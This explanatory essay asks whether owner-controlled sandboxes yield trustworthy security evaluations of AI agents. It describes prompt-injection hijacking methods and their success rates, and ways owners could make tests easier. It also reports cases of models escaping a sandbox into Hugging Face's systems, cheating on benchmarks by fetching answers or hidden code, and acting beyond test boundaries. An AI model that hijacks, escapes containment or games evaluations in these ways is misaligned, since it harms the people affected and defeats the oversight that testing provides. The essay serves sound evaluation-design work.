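# Can an owner-controlled sandbox be trusted for security evaluations of AI agents?

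## Who controls the sandbox when an AI agent's security is tested?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending email or making payments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards agency NIST, defines agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as one or more generative models plus the "scaffolding software" that equips them with tools. An agent with a security flaw can pay a thief or email out a customer list. Companies therefore want somebody to attack their agents before criminals do, preferably in a sandbox, a bounded, monitored environment where the agent can act without affecting real systems.

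The *owner* is the party whose agent is being tested, regardless of whether it developed the model or only deploys it, and regardless of who wrote the sandbox software. The *tester* runs the evaluation and signs the findings. The *relying party* acts on those findings, and may be a customer deciding whether to buy, an insurer, a regulator or the public. A sandbox is *owner-controlled* if the owner supplies it and can change its configuration, defences, data or logs without the tester's consent. A tester can accurately report everything that happened in such a sandbox, but the report still describes an environment that the owner arranged.

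### What counts as a sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox limits what an untrusted program can access. AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised field trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, complain that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence. They define a sandbox as "a controlled and instrumented environment" for testing and validating AI systems under bounded risk, "with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention, and evidence capture".

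They write the sandbox as eight components, *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*). Suppose a company sells an agent that reads suppliers' invoices in a mailbox and pays them. The agent is *U*, the system under test. The environment *E* is a mock mailbox and a mock bank, and the boundary *B* keeps payments from reaching a real bank. *C* is what the experimenter may vary, such as the text of the invoices. Monitors (*M*) observe the run, interventions (*I*) can stop it, and *A* is the evidence that remains afterwards. *R* is the residual risk, including whatever the test left out.

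A benchmark fixes the tasks and the metric so that people can compare scores, but a sandbox result needs more interpretation. Singh and colleagues treat it as a claim that, in a particular sandbox and under stated assumptions, the system had some property over the scenarios the experimenters ran. The result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions hold. One assumption is fidelity, meaning how closely the tested agent and environment match those in real use. Others concern which attacks the experimenters tried and what the monitors could see. Anyone can operate a sandbox under this definition, but the operator strongly influences whether those assumptions are true.

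### Three things a security evaluation may ask

A tester may want to know whether outsiders can hijack the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to send all future payments to a new account. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests in which the agent encounters the planted text while doing a legitimate task for its user. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

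The results also show that testers need freedom to design new attacks and repeat them. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have since replaced. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government testers then designed attacks for that particular model in a red-teaming exercise, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. In another trial, of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A tester who is allowed to try only a fixed list of attacks, once each, will probably underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

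Misuse tests are different because the user is the attacker. The tester asks how much damage the agent could do if it cooperated, for instance in a cyberattack. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the guardrails on a released model can hide its capabilities. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore often want a version without the refusals and filters.

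An agent may also exceed its permissions when nobody has tampered with it. CAISI lists this among the risks of agent systems and gives the example of "specification gaming", where a model satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which models inside OpenAI exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

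These questions call for different environments. A hijacking test should keep the guardrails that customers will have, because the attacker must get past them. A misuse test usually needs them turned off. To learn whether the invoice agent respects its permissions, the tester needs the real permissions, plus something just outside them that the agent could reach if it tried. Passing one of these tests is very little evidence that the agent would pass the other two.

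### The parts of a test environment

A hijacking test might start with the tester placing a poisoned invoice in the mock mailbox, which is part of the test data. The software around the model, called a scaffold or agent harness, fetches the message and sends its text to the model endpoint, the address where the model receives prompts and returns answers. The model responds with a request to use a tool, in this case the payment function. A guardrail may then intervene. It could be a filter that looks for suspicious text, a permission check, or a rule that a human must approve large payments. If the request gets through, the tool acts, and the network rules determine which machines it can reach. The logs record all this. Finally, a scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges whether the attack worked.

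Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and its harness together, so a finding about the bare model may not carry over to the product. It also notes that the transcript of a run can differ from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test of success is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a scorer that reads only the invoice agent's closing message could miss a payment that went through.

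### How different parties can hold different parts

The parts of a test setup can run on different machines and belong to different parties. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separates them by design. Inspect is an evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, records the steps and grades the result. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

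When a model calls a tool to list the files in a directory, for example, the tool's code runs in Inspect's own process and passes one command through an interface to the sandbox, typically a container (an isolated compartment on a computer). The sandbox runs the command and returns the output to Inspect, which passes it to the model. UK AISI has helped several other testers adopt these sandboxes, including CAISI and two non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research.

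People easily misjudge where the sandbox's boundary lies. UK AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* explains that creating a container does not move the tools, agents or scorers into it; only the work they request through the interface runs there. A web-search tool runs outside the container, so it can still use the internet when a rule cuts the container off from the network. That rule is one line in the configuration Inspect generates. A custom file replaces that configuration entirely, and if it omits the line, the container can normally reach the internet. Logs can also have gaps. When a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, the built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end of it and still report success.

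The design lets the tester and the owner share control in several ways. The container can run on the tester's computer or on the machines of a cloud firm such as Modal or Daytona. One test can use several containers, such as one for the agent and another for the machine it attacks, each built from a different party's files. A tester could keep the harness, the scorer and the logs while the owner supplied the mock bank. The tester would then have its own record of every command it sent and every reply it received, but it would still have to trust the owner about what the container held before the test began.

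Commercial agent software can have the same separation. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for a beta product, describes a harness that runs the agent loop, calls the model and handles approvals, and a sandbox that holds the files and runs commands. OpenAI recommends the split partly so that audit logs and human review can stay outside any single container. Running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for a prototype, but it puts orchestration and the model's work inside the same boundary.

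### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the owner hosts everything. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives instructions for this in *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*. The owner copies its agent's architecture, tools and data flows into a separate environment with its own memory and permissions. It replaces services with mocks where the test doesn't need a real connection, writes down what is in scope, and stores the logs in its own account. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to find its own bugs. But if the owner follows it when an outside tester signs the result and a customer relies on it, the owner still chooses which services to mock and keeps the logs.

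A tester can instead host the environment and connect to the agent through an interface. According to Charnock and colleagues, most third-party evaluations of the most advanced models have worked roughly this way, with testers sending prompts over the network to a version of the model through a programming interface (API). For its hijacking experiments, CAISI built its own environment from AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich with simulated workspace, travel, chat and banking tools, and added a container to stand in for the user's computer.

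The tester then controls the tools, the data and the scorer, but the owner still controls the model endpoint and the terms of access. Access is often "black-box", meaning that the tester sees prompts and outputs but not the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even this depends on the developer's discretion, although CAISI and UK AISI have had deeper access before some releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. Testers may also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's own report, cited by Charnock and colleagues. If the endpoint provides only the model, the tester must supply the software around it, so the agent tested is not the one customers use.

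An outside firm can host the test for everyone. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a public contest on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, which is useful for a buyer to know, and a common host makes such comparisons easier. The host's competence matters, though, because it can misconfigure an environment too.

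The tester can instead work inside the owner's company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. This is called an embedded assessment, and METR first piloted it at Anthropic in March 2026. The tester can examine the systems the company really uses, while the owner continues to run the infrastructure.

The table gives the likely holder of each part. Contracts vary, and a tester should ask about every row.

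| Part | Owner hosts everything | Tester hosts the environment | Outside firm hosts it | Tester works inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Software around the model | Owner | Tester, or owner if the interface leads to the whole agent | Host or owner | Owner |
| Tools and data | Owner | Tester | Host | Owner |
| Network rules | Owner | Tester | Host | Owner |
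| Guardrails | Owner | Owner at the endpoint, tester elsewhere | Owner at the endpoint, host elsewhere | Owner |
| Scorer | Owner or tester | Tester | Host or tester | Tester |
| Logs | Owner | Tester, except those at the endpoint | Host, except those at the endpoint | Owner, with access for the tester |

The top row is the same throughout. Unless the owner hands over the model, the evaluator has to trust the owner for some part of the test.

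### Why owners offer their own sandbox

Owners have good reasons, including secrecy, for wanting the test on their own premises. A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on external access that testers who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Remote testing can also expose access credentials over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls. A company that only deploys an agent may have no model to protect, but it still has customers' data to protect.

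Integrations are hard to copy. The invoice agent may depend on an old accounting system, a set of permissions that grew over years and a mailbox with unusual filters. Charnock and colleagues make this point about AI developers, whose internal systems change constantly as staff give models new tools and permissions. A replica for outsiders soon goes out of date, and the outsiders have trouble verifying that it was ever accurate. An owner's own test environment may well be closer to the real system than anything a tester could build from documentation, so a tester who insists on building everything will sometimes get a worse test.

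A live test could also do harm. AWS warns that an agent in production that follows an attack's instructions will actually call the tool, send the email or alter its memory. Attack text left in that memory can influence how the agent later treats real users. A test that has the agent pay a fictitious supplier could spend real money.

Vetting outsiders, arranging secure access and answering their questions also take staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. A company that tests its agent during development already has a test environment, and lending it to the tester is the cheapest option.

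In their external-access paper, Charnock and colleagues think ordinary safeguards can probably handle the security and staffing problems. They suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, interfaces that allow analysis without handing over the model, and a dedicated liaison. Even without these measures, the owner's good reasons for holding the model, the confidential data and the integrations that nobody else can reproduce are much weaker reasons for also holding the scorer or the only copy of the logs. The logs are the harder case, because a full transcript of the invoice agent's work could contain the owner's private instructions to the model and the bank details of the owner's customers, and an owner acting in good faith might ask to edit it before anyone else reads it.

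## How can control of the sandbox change the result?

A hypothetical company has a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' mail and can issue payments. In real use, 10% of prompt injections succeed. In the company's sandbox, only 2% succeed, because the sandbox runs a stricter filter and lacks one of the live system's mail connectors, the software that brings in messages from a particular source. A tester who makes 150 attempts in the sandbox should expect 3 successes, compared with about 15 if the sandbox matched real use. Even if the tester reported every attempt truthfully, a customer would see a success rate that is one-fifth of the real one.

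Someone may have arranged the two differences to impress the tester. Or perhaps the connector broke in the spring and nobody repaired it, and an engineer tightened the filter for a demonstration. The numbers come out the same either way. Before a result says anything about real use, the tester has to establish five claims:

- *Identity*: the agent tested is the agent deployed.
- *Fidelity*: the agent's tools, data and permissions match those in real use.
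- *Difficulty*: attackers have the same routes in and meet the same defences as in real use.
- *Evidence*: the record of the test is complete, and nobody has altered it.
- *Isolation*: the test touches only what it should.

The missing connector makes the sandbox less faithful to the real system, and it also makes the test easier to pass because it closes a route of attack. The strict filter affects only the test's difficulty.

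Singh and colleagues propose that a reviewer grade the evidence on each relevant dimension as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and that the lowest grade cap the conclusion. Strong evidence on one dimension therefore can't make up for weak evidence on another. For a claim *D* about deployment, the cap is *L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*) over all *d* in Rel(*D*), where Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions the claim requires and *e*(*d*) is the grade on dimension *d*. In the purchasing agent's test, the missing connector sets the cap, and even a perfect log would not raise it. The rule limits what a reader may infer, but it doesn't give a probability that the agent is safe.

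### Is it the same agent?

An owner can put a different model behind the endpoint. Researchers have studied this mainly as a consumer problem, in which a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that the substitution may be intentional or not, and that the substitute could be a smaller model from the same family or a fine-tuned variant of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that send only some requests to the substitute. Substitution is hardest to detect when few requests are diverted, because most of the answers still come from the advertised model.

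*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and route them to the genuine model. An owner who hosts a security test can single out the tester more easily, because it already knows which account belongs to the tester. It could give that account an unusually cautious model and everyone else the normal one. Odd behaviour at the endpoint would not prove this, because, as *API-TAIL* points out, an honest provider may serve the right model under deployment settings that the auditor would not have chosen.

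When testers work before release, the version they test is likely to differ unintentionally from the released one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development) as well as the final launch candidates. UK AISI received an early version of the safeguards. A finding about those safeguards applies to the released product only if later changes would not alter that finding. Products also keep changing after release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

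The same model can behave differently under different instructions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes hijacking tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo, the public framework that CAISI also used. Under the default system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any task, no attack succeeded in the reported trials. But in the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions because the request left out details, so the result is weak evidence that it could resist attacks. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A company could easily test its purchasing agent with the default prompt and then, after complaints about constant questions, deploy it with the second prompt.

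Some facts about the agent are visible only inside the owner's company. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. It also relied on OpenAI to share any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR stated that it had not independently verified these assurances, but it published a table of them, so readers can see which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's word.

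### The agent's surroundings and the attacks on it

AWS advises companies to make the test environment resemble production closely enough to produce valid findings. The resemblance needed depends on the attack. *LivePI* (2026) argues that earlier injection studies are less informative about agents that work among saved files, conversation history, network services and real accounts. The study ran OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a server set up to resemble production. Similarly, a purchasing agent with an empty mailbox would be a poor subject for an attack that refers to last month's conversation with a supplier. The agent's permissions also affect the result. If the test account can pay at most $100, a fraudulent request for $40,000 will fail even if the agent tries to pay it.

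Poor fidelity can also make an agent or its defences look worse than they are. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark whose tasks all shared a handful of emails and files and one database table. Many tasks referred to files that didn't exist, and the benchmark counted the resulting "file not found" errors as a defence wrongly blocking legitimate work. A high rate of wrongful blocking in runs with no defence revealed the error.

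*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared two routes of attack on 13 models in AgentDojo. It put the same malicious text in either a tool's output or the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does, and held everything else fixed. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. An owner could make either model look safe by leaving out the route that works more often against it.

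For most models in the study, the two rates differed much less. A tester who used only tool outputs would have underestimated the worse rate by 1.4 percentage points for the median model. The average was 9.1 points, largely because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. So omitting a route will often make little difference, but a tester who can't try it has no good way to tell whether the agent is an exception.

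How well a defence works can also depend on the attack route. Sakib and colleagues found that repeating the user's instruction to the model substantially reduced attacks through tool outputs, but much more vulnerability remained through tool descriptions. An owner acting in good faith could demonstrate this defence convincingly in a sandbox that did not allow attacks through tool descriptions.

### The record and the boundary

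The benchmark that Shaw audited had more serious problems than missing files. Its software inserted an attack only if a text field contained one of four expected phrases. Otherwise it ran the task without the attack, gave no warning and counted the run as an attack trial. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. The scorer also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's legitimate task required the same tool. Shaw rescored the transcripts of 258 attack runs by checking what the agent had asked the tool to do, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

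The benchmark had kept only overall percentages, so nobody could have spotted these faults from its reports. Shaw found them by comparing the program's source code with its data. This is one researcher's audit of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that honest mistakes can produce plausible figures that are wrong by a factor of 18. The scoring fault made agents look more vulnerable, but an agent can also look safe because an attack never reached it.

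An owner who holds the only logs could deliberately create similar errors without forging anything, by leaving out the runs that went badly. Singh and colleagues observe that omitting failed scenarios from a report can change the apparent scope of a result even if every remaining record is authentic. Checking the remaining logs for signs of editing would not reveal the omission.

The same complete record can produce very different results under different scoring rules. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.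 METR considered none of the figures robust and published all three. A party that could choose the scoring rule after seeing the runs could have reported only the figure it preferred.

The owner may also control which findings are published. In the same evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

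Weak isolation can let an agent reach information that it shouldn't have, which inflates its score. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the secret answer from it. In another case, agents found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. Successful cheating of this kind was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. But according to NIST, the testing company Scale AI found that blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15%.

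The agent may also affect things outside the test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed the incidents to the combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models. Such incidents can make the test result unreliable as well as cause harm. If the purchasing agent emails a real supplier and the supplier answers, the tester no longer knows what caused the agent's next step.

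Too much isolation can also distort the result. Suppose an injection persuades the purchasing agent to pay a thief, but a network rule that exists only in the sandbox stops the payment. *Render Before Reading* distinguishes a strict count, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, from a relaxed count that includes attempts. This attack fails on the strict count, even though the agent did everything it could to send the money. An owner who controls the network rules can therefore lower the strict attack success rate without making the agent harder to fool.

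### Which direction is "easier"?

The usual worry about owner-controlled tests is that the owner might make the test easier, but what that means depends on the test's purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about a model's capabilities, claims about how well safeguards resist attack, and comparisons between models. In a hijacking test, the owner benefits if attacks fail. In a dangerous-capability test, the owner benefits if the agent looks weak, because there is then less reason to restrict it. In a sales comparison, the owner wants the agent to look strong. The same change to a sandbox can therefore help owners in one test and hurt them in another.

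| Change to the sandbox | Hijacking test | Dangerous-capability test | Sales comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Helps the owner, as fewer attacks get through | Helps, as refusals hide what the agent can do | Hurts if it blocks legitimate work |
| Missing tool | Helps if the attack needed the tool | Helps, as the agent can do less | Hurts if the tasks need the tool |
| Smaller budget of computation for the agent | Could go either way | Helps, as the agent gives up sooner | Hurts on long tasks |
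| Answers within the agent's reach | Little effect | Hurts, as the agent looks more capable | Helps |

The budget can have a large effect. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of multi-step cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. An owner who set the lower limit would make its agent look less dangerous without changing the agent. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as performance under that budget and harness, rather than as the most the model can do.

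Strict defences make agents perform worse on tests of usefulness. When Shaw had a second model review every action proposed by GPT-5.6 Terra, security did not improve, and the share of legitimate tasks blocked rose to 11.5%. An owner who wanted good results for both security and usefulness might be tempted to run the security test with the reviewer on and the sales demonstration with it off. Each result would be accurate for its own configuration, but no customer could buy an agent that achieved both.

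A sandbox that treats every competing product identically can still favour one of them. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models, and 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order when the attack moved from the tool's output to its description. A vendor whose model does well against attacks through tool outputs could propose a shared test that used only those attacks, and its rivals might have trouble explaining why it was unfair.

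### Training the agent in the test environment

Companies build sandboxes partly to improve their agents, and using a sandbox this way can spoil the result even if it exactly copies the live system. For example, the purchasing agent's developers might attack it every night with the same 200 poisoned invoices. Whenever one worked, they would add its wording to the filter or train the model on a corrected version of the run, until after a few months none of the 200 worked.

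The agent may have learned to compare any change of bank details with earlier invoices, which would protect it anywhere. It may instead have learned to distrust the dozen fictitious suppliers in the mock mailbox, or to recognise that it is in a test. Either way, it gets a perfect score on the 200 invoices. If the tester uses the same mailbox and similar attacks, the result mostly measures how thoroughly the developers worked through their list. A thief with a new kind of invoice might succeed much more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and developers who work hard on security in their own sandbox may be especially prone to it.

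In one public example, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in 2025 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. LMArena later said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reports that in the published comparisons its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the ordinary version, which did much worse, placing 32nd according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

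Meta's case involved a ranking of popularity rather than security, and part of the problem was that Meta entered a different model from the one it released. But Meta did this on a site it did not run, whereas the owner of a sandbox can tune its agent against the mock data, the known attacks and often the scorer.

Shaw cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who broke eight defences against prompt injection using attacks designed to get around them, with success rates above 50%. A high score on attacks that the developers have already seen is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and the tester needs to ask which attacks and data the owner used during development.

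### Why more attempts do not help

A tester who worries that 150 attempts are too few may ask for more. This reduces random error, but it does nothing about the missing connector or the strict filter. Let *q* be the attack success rate in the sandbox, *r* the rate in real use and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the expected squared error of the sandbox result, as an estimate of the rate in real use, is

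(*q* − *r*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*.

The number of attempts appears only in the second term. For the purchasing agent, *q* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.10, so the first term is 0.0064. With 150 attempts, the second term is about 0.00013. The mismatch between the sandbox and real use therefore accounts for 98% of the total, and running more attempts could reduce the total by at most 2%.

More data can make the tester confident of the wrong answer. With 3 successes in 150 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 5.7%. With 300 successes in 15,000, it narrows to between 1.8% and 2.2%. Both intervals exclude 10%, the rate in real use. If the sandbox's rate were 10%, only about one in 8,000 tests of 150 attempts would produce 3 or fewer successes. A tester who assumed that the sandbox matched real use would therefore reject the correct figure with apparent statistical justification.

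If a thief sends ten independent injections to a customer's agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% at the sandbox's rate and 65% at the real one. Singh and colleagues list "quantity mistaken for coverage" among the ways sandbox evidence fails, and the purchasing agent is a simple example. The tester would learn more from another 150 attempts with the connector restored and the live filter settings copied over than from 15,000 attempts without those repairs.

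## Does the owner gain from making the sandbox easier?

Suppose the company that sells the purchasing agent knows that its sandbox lacks a mail connector and runs a stricter filter than the live system. It could fix both before the tester arrives. A large customer will sign a contract worth $10 million in profit if the agent passes a hijacking test, and the company's engineers put the chance of passing at 40% with the fixes and 90% without them. Leaving the sandbox as it is therefore raises the company's expected profit by half of $10 million, or $5 million.

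Call this gain *G*. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches the company, and *L* the loss it would then suffer in damages, fines and departing customers. Softening the sandbox pays if

*G* > *pL*.

If *L* is $20 million, softening the test pays whenever *p* is below 5/20, or 25%. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $2 million, so the company gains $3 million on average. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the owners with the strongest motive to soften a test are those whose agents would probably fail it. A company whose agent already had a 95% chance of passing an honest test could gain at most $500,000 from softening it, and a 2.5% chance of detection would cancel that out.

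The inequality assumes that the company keeps the $5 million even if it gets caught. If it has to return the money and also loses *L*, softening is profitable only if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*. The threshold for *p* then falls to *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 20%.

A tester can raise *p* by comparing the sandbox with the live system or by keeping its own copy of the logs. So can customers who investigate thefts and employees who can safely report what they know. Customers can raise *L* by making the owner promise in the contract that the sandbox matches real use. Doubling *L* to $40 million halves the threshold to 12.5%. But a start-up with only $3 million can't lose $20 million, so even certain detection would not deter it unless it also had to forfeit the gain. In that case, *p* would have to reach 62.5%.

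The chance of a penalty, *p*, also depends on what the customer has to prove. Suppose half of testers would notice the missing connector, but only one in five of those could show that the company left it out on purpose. Then *p* is 10% if the penalty applies only to deliberate softening, but 50% if the contract makes the owner liable for any serious mismatch, whatever the reason.

### When nobody decides to cheat

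The inequality describes a deliberate decision, but a sandbox can also become too easy without anyone intending it. Its builders make dozens of small choices about what to copy, and they would all like the agent to pass. Each choice has a good reason. An engineer might leave out the old accounting system because it would take three weeks to reproduce, and someone else might replace the real suppliers' messy emails with tidy ones because of privacy rules.

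They are also likely to check the test more carefully when the agent fails, because they see no reason to look for errors when it passes. Suppose the sandbox starts with ten accidental differences from real use, five that make the test harder and five that make it easier. The team fixes four of the differences that make it harder, but only one of those that make it easier. The finished sandbox has four errors in the agent's favour and one against it, even though every repair made the sandbox more accurate.

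A heavier penalty for fraud would do little to prevent this, because nobody on the team thinks of it as fraud. Liability for any mismatch would give the company a reason to investigate passes as carefully as failures. But the engineer who wants to finish by Friday would still bear almost none of the loss, which may come two years later under a different manager.

### Owners who want a hard test

An owner who is looking for bugs loses by making the sandbox easier. If a flaw in the purchasing agent has a 20% chance of costing its owner $30 million, finding it first is worth up to $6 million. In a private bug hunt, the owner is also the one relying on the results, so an easier sandbox would only mislead the owner. Many companies that build their own test environments are in this position, so owner control alone doesn't mean that a sandbox is easy.

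*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of steam boiler inspection. After a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices. A business whose boiler explodes loses property and perhaps workers, so it has a reason to want a strict inspector.

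For AI agents, the owner's incentive to test rigorously depends heavily on who pays when something goes wrong. If the purchasing agent sends a customer's money to a thief and the customer bears the loss, the company that sold the agent has less reason to look for the flaw. Koivula and Tlaie argue that laws should clearly make developers liable, and that insurers should charge substantially less to companies that undergo credible independent evaluations. They admit that insurance is harder to arrange for AI than for cars, because the harms could be global and affect many policyholders at once. A discount could also encourage soft tests if the insurer accepted any certificate, but an insurer that expects to pay the claims has good reason to check.

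Repeat business also discourages the owner from making the sandbox easier. If a scandal would drive away customers who bring in $4 million a year and would otherwise have stayed for five years, the company risks losing $20 million in revenue, plus the cost of any lawsuits. A vendor that expects to be sold or to run out of money next year has much less to lose.

None of this guarantees an honest certificate, because a company can test its agent rigorously in private and still want an easy public test. It could attack the purchasing agent in a faithful sandbox, fix flaws it found, and then invite the outside tester into an easier sandbox if the remaining flaws were expensive to repair. A tester who hears about an impressive internal programme should ask whether the certificate will be based on tests in the same sandbox.

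### Who chooses and pays the tester

The owner usually also chooses and pays the tester. A tester who keeps asking about the missing connector may not get next year's contract, and so has a reason to accept the sandbox as it is, even if nobody asks them to lie. The prospect of repeat business therefore discourages the tester from questioning the sandbox, even though it encourages the owner to be honest with customers.

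Letting the owner choose the tester makes this worse, even if most testers are strict. Suppose 30% of testers would accept the sandbox without asking about connectors. An owner who picks one tester at random has a 30% chance of getting a lenient one, but an owner who approaches five and sees how each responds has an 83% chance of finding at least one.

Koivula and Tlaie point out that many organisations that assess AI are small, so losing one client can hurt them badly. Some assessors come from AI companies and still hold shares in them, and others may hope to work at one later. Koivula and Tlaie compare the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

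*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce, but it does not reduce the auditor's dependence on the fee.

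### If the owner can falsify what the test sees

The economics paper *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models the problem mathematically. A tested party always wants approval, and a decision-maker wants to approve only if quality meets some baseline. A designer who shares the decision-maker's interests announces the test. The tested party can then secretly make its quality look better or worse than it is, at a cost that rises with the gap between its real and apparent quality. This cost can include expected fines and damage to reputation, so the *pL* in the inequality is one example.

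Suppose a customer will tolerate an attack success rate of up to 5% in real use. Approval is worth $5 million to the owner, and each percentage point by which the sandbox understates the real rate costs the owner $2 million in expected penalties. If the pass mark is 5%, an owner whose agent has a real rate of 7% will make the sandbox understate it by two points, at a cost of $4 million, and pass. Doing this is worthwhile for any agent with a real rate between 5% and 7.5%, so some agents that exceed the customer's limit are approved.

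Setting the pass mark at 2.5% solves the problem in this case. The owner of the 7% agent would have to fake 4.5 points at a cost of $9 million, so it doesn't try. The owner of a 4% agent has to fake only 1.5 points, which is worth the $3 million it costs. Every acceptable agent passes and every unacceptable one fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this faking by acceptable candidates "productive falsification", and they prove that under their assumptions an optimal test has to induce it. A security tester may find this hard to accept, since an honest owner's 4% agent would fail.

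If faking is easier, even the strictest pass mark can't deter everyone from it. The designer then does best to approve some unacceptable candidates with a limited probability, so that they have less reason to fake a top result. If faking is easier still, the designer also has to reject some acceptable candidates. If faking takes no effort, no test conveys any information, and the decision-maker does what she would have done without one.

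The model's setting resembles a security evaluation in which the tester chooses the attacks and the pass mark while the owner controls the sandbox. Its assumption that larger deceptions take more effort or risk fits less well. One line in a filter's configuration might reduce an agent's apparent attack success rate from 30% to zero as easily as from 6% to 5%. If a large deception takes no more effort or risk than a small one, a stricter pass mark loses most of its effect. The tester would also need a good estimate of the effort and risk to the owner, and the model covers only deliberate falsification. So the practical lesson for a customer comes mostly from the extreme case. If an owner cares only about passing and can change the sandbox without any risk of consequences, the customer should ignore the pass.

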